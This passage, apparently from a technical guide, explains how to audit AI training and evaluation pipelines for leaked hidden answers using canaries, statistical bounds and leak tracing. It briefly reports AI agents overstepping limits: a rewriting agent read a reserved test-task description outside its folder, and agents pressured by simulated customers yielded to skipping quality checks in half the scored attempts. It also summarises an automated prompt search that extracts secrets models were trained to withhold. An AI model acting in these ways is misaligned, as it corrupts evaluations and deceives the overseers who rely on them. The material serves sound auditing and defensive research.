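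Canaries also affect each other. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36. When the training data also included canaries that appeared more often, the median for those that appeared four times rose to the maximum of 13.29. An auditor who repeats a positive control 64 times to confirm that the test works could therefore make the model remember the other canaries better. It is safer to put heavily repeated controls in a separate training run.

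The tests may also miss information that a model has memorized. The researchers point out that another prompt might extract a code that theirs did not, so low exposure does not guarantee privacy.

### When the model learns only from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A document in the prompt can influence which responses earn rewards, but training doesn't teach the model to reproduce the document. A canary in the document may therefore leave no detectable trace in the weights, even if the document was used throughout training.

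Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, look for a change in behavior instead. They consider a customer who uploads private documents to a company's model and wants to know whether the company uses them in training. The customer plants a habit in three steps:

1. Add a rare phrase, such as "Protocol Marker" followed by a random code, to some documents.
2. Ask questions about those documents, with an instruction to include an unusual string such as "ZXYPRKLMQST" in the answer if the document contains the phrase.
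3. Give slightly better feedback to answers that include the string.

If the company trains on the documents along with the feedback, the model may learn to connect the phrase with the string. The customer then gives the trained model new documents, with and without the phrase, and measures how much the phrase raises the probability of the string.

To test the method, the researchers trained 100 small models on each of two tasks. Half of the models trained with the documents and half without them. Canaries made up 1% of the training examples. The researchers set the detection threshold so that it falsely flagged 10% of the models trained without documents:

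| Canary and task | Models correctly flagged | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral, answering questions | 67% | 33% to 77% |
| Behavioral, summarizing meetings | 60% | 43% to 71% |
| Random string in the document, answering questions | 10% | 3% to 37% |

Testing for the random string did no better than chance. So if a pipeline trains by reinforcement learning, failing to find a random marker in the model is almost no evidence that the marked text wasn't used.

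The behavioral signal is real but weak. On the question-answering task, the phrase made the string only about 8% more likely on average, so the test has to combine results from many documents. The effect was much stronger in the reward model, a separate model that predicts the feedback and supplies the rewards, but only about 17% to 23% of it reached the final model. The signal was weaker with canaries in 0.5% of the examples and almost disappeared at 0.1%.

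A 10% false-positive rate is also high for an accusation. If 5% of companies secretly trained on such documents, only about 26% of the companies this test flagged would actually have done so. The customer would need repeated tests or other evidence.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an outsider could supply 1% of the training examples because datasets for this kind of training are often small. In a set of 31,000, that would take 310 conversations. But this assumes that the company doesn't filter them out, and the test also needs the model's probabilities, which not every company provides. A team that runs its own training can instead search the prompts and feedback that the training program receives, which is much easier.

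### Teachers that see hidden information

Some training methods use hidden information on purpose. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model, with a single set of weights, acts as both teacher and student. The student gets only the task, while the teacher also gets extra information about it, such as the list of actions a stronger model used to solve it.

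In the main method, the teacher attempts the task and receives a reward. Its training also includes a penalty for behaving too differently from the student, which discourages solutions that the student would be unlikely to produce. The student then learns from the teacher's attempts. The full objective is

*J* = α *J*(teacher) + (1 − α) *J*(student),

where α sets how much of the training goes to each role. At α = 1, only the teacher trains directly.

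On a travel-planning benchmark, Qwen3-8B passed 23.6% of new tasks before training and 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training with the hidden information, it passed 44.1% without having that information during the test. The information came from 45 training tasks and the test used 180 others, so this isn't a leak. The score would mean much less if the teacher had seen solutions to the test tasks.

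The best travel-planning result came with α = 1, so the student improved without training directly on any examples. An auditor could therefore search the student's prompts and training examples and find nothing, even if hidden information had influenced the shared weights. The audit table needs a separate row for everything the teacher receives, and the auditor should check that none of it comes from the test tasks.

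The teacher may also mention the hidden information in its reasoning, for example by writing "the hint says to look up the customer first". A student that learns from this could start referring to hints it doesn't have. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that the teacher and student differed sharply on words such as "hint". They added a penalty for using these words too often, but it made little difference to final performance.

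A list of words is also a weak leak detector. It would flag a harmless sentence that mentions a hint, but miss a teacher that wrote the hidden answer as if it had worked it out. A marker would miss this too, but the auditor can estimate how often it happens by giving the teacher wrong information for some tasks and checking how often the teacher follows it.

Training can also leak information from the model's private reasoning to the program that calculates its reward. A developer may want the program to score only the final answer, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning just to raise its reward. The auditor can check for this leak by putting a marker in the reasoning field and searching the reward program's inputs for it, or by running an invariance test, which replaces the reasoning, keeps the answer, and checks whether the reward changes.

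### What the BIG-bench string can prove

BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, includes a notice in its files that benchmark data should never appear in training data. The notice contains a unique identifier, mainly so that people who collect training data can discard every document that contains the identifier. This works only if they search for it and copies of the tasks still include the notice.

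People also use the string to test models. Several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have reproduced it from memory. The string was therefore probably in their training data, but the test tasks may not have been. A model could also have learned the string from discussions of benchmark contamination, or from unrelated documents whose writers included it to keep them out of training data.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provides much stronger evidence. It discloses that parts of BIG-bench accidentally entered the training data, and it excludes the benchmark from its results. OpenAI found this by checking for the benchmark's material, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the model can recite an identifier.

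A model that can't reproduce the canary string may still have trained on the hidden information. The copies in its training data may have lacked the notice, or the notice may have appeared too few times for the model to memorize it. The auditor should also turn off web search during the test, because a model with search could look the string up.

Developers of a new benchmark could learn more by giving each file its own string and keeping similar strings unpublished as controls. If a model ranked one file's string far above the controls, the auditor would know which file to investigate. But the model might have learned the string without learning the answers next to it.

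## Reading the result and acting on it

A scan with no hits puts an upper bound on how often the pipeline leaks, and that bound depends on the number of runs and the quality of the scanner. A hit is stronger evidence, but it creates more work because the auditor has to find everything the leaked text influenced.

### What zero hits support

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An auditor can answer these questions with numbers.

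Suppose each run leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all stay clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that reduces this chance to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound, and the approximation works well above about 30 runs. After 300 clean runs, the approximate upper bound on the rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, a streak that long would happen less than about 5% of the time.

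A scanner that misses leaks weakens the bound. If it finds a share *s* of them, called its recall, a run produces a hit with probability *p*·*s*. The limit of 3/*n* then applies to *p*·*s*, so the limit on *p* is 3/(*n*·*s*):

| Clean runs | Recall | Upper bound on the share of runs that leak |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.6 | 1.0% |

Positive controls give an estimate of *s*, but the estimate is rough if there are only a few controls. If the scan finds 12 of 20, the estimate is 0.6, but the true recall could be as low as 0.39 at 95% confidence. That would raise the bound for 300 runs to about 2.5%. The controls also have to resemble real leaks, because a scanner that finds every copied marker may miss every paraphrased answer.

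Recall isn't enough to describe a detector that raises false alarms. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks among cooperating agents, uses a language model as one of its detectors. That detector found 92.6% of the leaks in labeled transcript segments and falsely flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. On 300 clean segments, it would raise about 19 false alarms. An auditor using it would reach zero hits only after reviewers had dismissed every false alarm, and reviewers sometimes dismiss a real leak.

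### Why 800 markers are not 800 trials

The 800 markers in each run of the 200-task example are not independent trials, which the formula requires, because they all pass through the same code. Hundreds leak together or none do, depending on whether the prompt builder sends whole records. A single clean run therefore doesn't justify the 0.4% bound that the formula gives for 800 trials.

If the markers in a run are perfectly correlated, the run counts as one trial, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the leak rate. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction for clustered data makes 800 markers worth about ten independent ones, for a bound of roughly 26%. Extra markers help the auditor trace a leak and make it more likely that at least one survives a rewrite, but measuring how often the pipeline leaks takes more runs.

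The runs may also not be independent. Repeating a deterministic run 300 times with the same tasks and seeds gives only one independent trial, and successive rounds of a loop affect each other because they share a memory. The auditor should vary whatever varies in normal use and restart the count after a code change. Even then, the audit can miss leaks that occur only under rare conditions. If a leak happens only when a certain tool fails, and the tool fails in one run in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs include no failure.

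More runs don't help with a sink that nobody scanned, because recall there is zero and 3/(*n*·*s*) has no finite value however large *n* is. *Missing data as data* makes the related point that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is better evidence than hearing of none from 10%. Generalizing from scanned sinks to unscanned ones is harder than generalizing from some residents to others, because clean prompts reveal very little about error messages.

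Runs and tests that produced no measurement therefore need their own category. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) tested whether a hacking agent would contact a forbidden machine on its network. The agent made no contact in 14 pilot runs, and the paper lists a fifteenth as unmeasured instead of counting it as another run without contact. A further 20 runs also recorded no contact, but that result is still consistent with a true contact rate of up to 14%.

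Srivastava and colleagues apply the same rule to a test in which simulated customers pressured an agent, for example to skip its quality checks. The scripts called for 40 such attempts. Nine never happened, and seven came in the customer's last message, so the agent had no chance to respond. The team scored only the other 24, and the agents resisted half of them. Counting the 16 untested attempts as passes would have raised the resistance rate to 70%.

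### Why one leak is easier to establish than none

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study this difference for language models that hold a secret. They fix the set of allowed prompts, the decoding method, and a test for whether a reply counts as a leak. A *witness* is a prompt, together with any random choices made during decoding, that makes the model leak. Anyone can check a witness by running the model on it once.

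An auditor who can only submit prompts and see whether each one makes the model leak has to try every allowed prompt before certifying that none does, because any untried prompt could cause a leak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens.

Seeing the model's code doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Feng and Stiller show how to build a model that outputs its secret exactly when the prompt solves a given logic puzzle, so proving that the model never leaks means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether a leak exists is therefore NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Certifying that no leak exists is co-NP-complete, so no general method can give short, easily checked proofs of safety unless NP = co-NP.

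When a model's replies are random, one leaking reply proves that a leak is possible, but not that it happens more than, say, 1% of the time. A certified 1% limit can therefore be correct even after a leak has been found. To certify such a limit, the auditor has to determine what fraction of the random outcomes leak for every prompt, which makes exact certification even harder in general (co-NP^PP-complete).

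Certification takes only polynomial time for a class of simplified attention models that process short stretches of text separately and then combine them once, but it is hard again for a design that combines information across the whole text twice. These results concern idealized models, not the ones that companies deploy. A trusted filter gives a much simpler guarantee. If it replaces every reply that fails the leak test with a safe one, no failing reply can get out.

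### How a limited search misses leaks

In the same paper, Feng and Stiller measured what a limited audit misses. They trained open models to know invented 16-character secrets and, in the same training, to refuse requests for them. An automated search then evolved prompts to extract the secrets, covering 423 combinations of secret and model. On average, 82.21% of the secrets remained unrecovered after 16 queries per combination, and 51.13% after 256. A team that stopped at 16 queries would have missed almost two thirds of the secrets recovered by 256.

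For 48 combinations, most of which the search had also covered, they wrote a fixed list of 4,096 prompts per secret and ran all of them, so they knew exactly which ones leaked. At least one prompt leaked in 30 of the 48. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41.06% of those 30, on average. Most of the misses come from 13 secrets that leaked on seven prompts or fewer:

| Leaking prompts out of 4,096 | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
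|---|---|
| 1 | 3,892 |
| 7 | 1,426 |
| 20 | 569 |

Smarter selection helped less than one might expect. A method that favored prompts resembling earlier hits found 27.55% of the leaking prompts in 256 tries, while random selection would find 6.25%. But it still missed 43.33% of the leaking secrets entirely, because it had nothing to learn from until its first hit. (Both figures for the guided method are medians over ten repetitions.)

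Processing the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time also changed 342 of 196,608 leak verdicts, which is about 13% of the prompts that leaked under either method. One secret leaked once in the grouped run but never in the one-at-a-time run. An exact repeat of the one-at-a-time run reproduced every reply.

### Comparing six leakage judges

All of these counts depend on recognizing a leak. In a separate test, Feng and Stiller applied six judges to 26,854 stored replies and compared how often each one reported a leak with a reference count of 6,426. The reference test removes spaces and punctuation, looks for the complete secret, and searches again after decoding any Base64. Three judges know the secret and three don't:

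| Judge | What it looks for | Knows the secret? | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The secret as written | Yes | Misses altered or encoded copies |
| Normalized match | The secret after cleaning the text | Yes | Misses encoded copies |
| Reconstruction | The same, plus one round of Base64 decoding | Yes | Agrees by definition, since it is the reference test |
| Keyword rule | A word such as "code" and a long string | No | Flags ordinary text |
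| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Unsafe content in general | No | Answers a different question |
| Qwen3-32B | Whether the reply reveals the requested code | No | Cannot recognize an invented code |

Simple matching can only undercount leaks here, but the judges without the secret can also overcount them. For example, the keyword rule would flag the refusal "I can't share the access code because it is confidential", since "confidential" is long enough to count as a suspicious string. Qwen3-32B reads only the first 1,000 characters of each reply, so it misses any leak after that point.

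An additional detector shows how much it matters to check for the exact secret. It flags any 16 characters that have the right form for a secret, whether or not they are the correct one. It caught every leak, as its design guarantees, but only 56.37% of its 11,400 alarms were correct, and the other 4,974 were for the wrong string.

### What carries over to pipeline scans

The last finding also applies here, so a scanner should search for the exact markers listed in the registry. A search for anything that resembles a marker would also flag request numbers and file hashes. A hit is again a witness, made up of a file, a position and a registry entry, and a second person can check it in a minute. The warning about rare leaks still applies, as does the one about batching, because a model could write a different summary at another batch size.

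The percentages don't apply to other setups because they depend on how those models learned and hid their secrets. A faulty prompt builder, for example, may leak every time.

Only some of the difficulty of certifying models applies to pipelines. A string search covers all of the captured text, so it can establish that a particular run contains no exact marker in that text. It can't establish that the pipeline won't leak on another input. A simple structure helps with this, as it does with models. If one short function builds every prompt from a list of allowed fields, a programmer can check that it never reads the rubric, whatever the task. This check doesn't rule out answers hidden in the allowed fields.

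### After a hit

Suppose the scan of the 200-task loop finds registry entry 412, the marker inside task 57's rubric, at character 1882 of `adaptive_prompt_04.txt`.

The auditor should first confirm the hit by opening the captured file at that position and checking that entry 412 isn't a positive control and that the optimizer, not the scanner, wrote the file. This takes a few minutes for an exact match with a long random marker. The auditor should also copy the evidence somewhere the pipeline can't read, because the repair will delete the originals.

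After a canary hit, the pipeline shouldn't adopt the new prompt, start another round or publish a score until someone finds the cause. Software can enforce this by treating a hit as a failed build. Going back to an earlier prompt is safe only if the trace shows that the leak began after that prompt.

To trace the leak, the auditor searches all the captured text for the first appearance of the same marker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) makes this easier in tests that span several sessions by recording the session in which each canary first appeared. In our example, the marker first appears in the optimizer's request after round 3. The request contains the judge's whole message, although the pipeline should pass on only the score. It also contains the rationale markers from the other 199 tasks, so the leak is much larger than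 the reported hit.

The auditor next traces everything derived from the leaked text. They start a list with that request, add whatever its reader wrote, then add whatever the readers of those texts wrote, and continue until the list stops growing. If the team discovered the leak only after round 6, the list includes prompts 4 to 6, 600 transcripts, any lessons saved from them, and any model checkpoint trained on them. Without a record of which components read which texts, the safe assumption is that the leak affected everything written after the request by any component that could have seen it.

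In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), agents learn to train neural networks, and a second set of agents rewrites their instructions between runs. The team searched 19,844 recorded tool calls for access to files outside the agents' own folders and manually checked the 12 suspicious calls by the rewriting agents. One of these agents had read the description of a task reserved for the final test, so the team barred further use of the resulting instructions and the one later version derived from them.

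But the rewriting agents could also read change notes from other branches of the archive, so the information may have spread to instructions with no direct link to the exposed ones. The paper does not determine whether it did. According to the paper, a complete audit would track what the archive contained and who read it over time, including whether the exposed notes stayed visible after the exclusion. The effect may have been small, since the agent had read a description and not the answers, but nobody can confirm this from the existing records.

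The team should repair the earliest faulty step, which in our example is the code that builds the optimizer's request. It should then restore the prompt, the memory and any model to their versions from before the leak. Deleting only the marker or the sentence about task 57 would leave in place whatever else the optimizer learned from 200 rationales.

A regression test should try to recreate the leak by sending a marked rationale through the repaired code, and should fail if the marker reaches the optimizer. It has to fail on the old code first, or it may not be testing the bug. It should then run automatically before every set of evaluations, like the leak check from Canedo and Chethan.

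Finally, the team re-runs everything affected, which here means round 4 onward. The leak can still have some influence after a re-run, so Ye and Lin also list the parts of their grading scheme that date from before their fix.

### Correcting or withdrawing a score

A team can correct an old score if it knows which tasks the leak affected and the other tasks don't depend on them. For example, in an evaluation with no loop, the actor passed 150 of 200 tasks. Ten answers had leaked, each into its own task's prompt, and the actor passed nine of those ten tasks and 141 of the other 190. Without the leak, the score would have been between 70.5% (141 of 200) and 75.5% (151 of 200).

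Dropping the ten tasks gives 74.2%, which is a fair estimate only if they were about as hard as the rest. Re-running them after the repair is better and takes little work. The corrected report should include both scores and explain the change.

The team should withdraw the score if the leak reached something all the tasks share, such as a prompt, a memory or the model's weights. It should do the same if the logs are too incomplete to show how far the leak spread, or if the leak helped only one of the systems in a comparison. In the loop above, the team can keep the scores from rounds 1 to 3 but should withdraw those from rounds 4 to 6. A re-run may give nearly the same numbers, but the team can't know that in advance.

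The 0-to-3 severity scale from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* helps with individual tasks, but how far a leak spread usually matters more than its severity. A leak rated 1 can put every later score in doubt if it is in a shared prompt, while one rated 3 on an isolated task means re-running only that task.

### What the audit report should state

The table lists what a reader needs to know, with invented entries for the 200-task loop:

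| Item | What to state | Specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Every judge-only field, and which ones hold a marker | Reference answer, rubric, label and rationale for 200 tasks; the label's marker is in a neighboring text field |
| Sinks | Each place searched, and where the text was captured | Actor prompts (from network requests), readable logs, experience summaries, adaptive prompts |
| Marker form | Length, alphabet, position and lifetime | 16 random characters from an alphabet of 32, inside the text where possible, new for each run |
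| Matching rules | Each kind of match and its threshold | Exact, normalized, decoded up to three times, and up to two wrong characters |
| Positive-control recall | Controls found and planted, for each sink | Prompts 40 of 40, logs 40 of 40, summaries 24 of 40, adaptive prompts 30 of 40 |
| Number of runs | What varied between them, and any without a measurement | 100 measured, with new seeds and task order; 2 more lost their logs and count as unmeasured |
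| Uncovered paths | Everything the actor could read that nobody scanned, and hand-offs without a capture | Error messages from the backup model provider; requests to the memory writer |
| Code version | Pipeline, scanner, models and batch size | Commit 4f2a9c1; model versions and batch size attached |
| Result | Hits, and a bound for each sink | No hits; at most 3% of runs leak into prompts, 3% into logs, 5% into summaries and 4% into adaptive prompts |

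The bound for summaries is the weakest because the memory writer dropped the marker in 16 of the 40 controls. Capturing the memory writer's requests would probably help more than doing another hundred runs, since the marker is still there before the rewrite. The four bounds don't combine into one for the whole pipeline because nobody scanned the backup provider's error messages.

A clean audit result should read "no markers reached these sinks in 100 runs", not "the benchmark has no leaks". For example, the database benchmark passed its marker search and label test even though the length of a description often gave away the answer.

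If the audit also tests a model's weights, the report needs more detail about training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* recommends stating the optimizer settings, the learning-rate schedule, the number of updates, when and how far apart the canaries appeared, and the delay between training on them and running the test.
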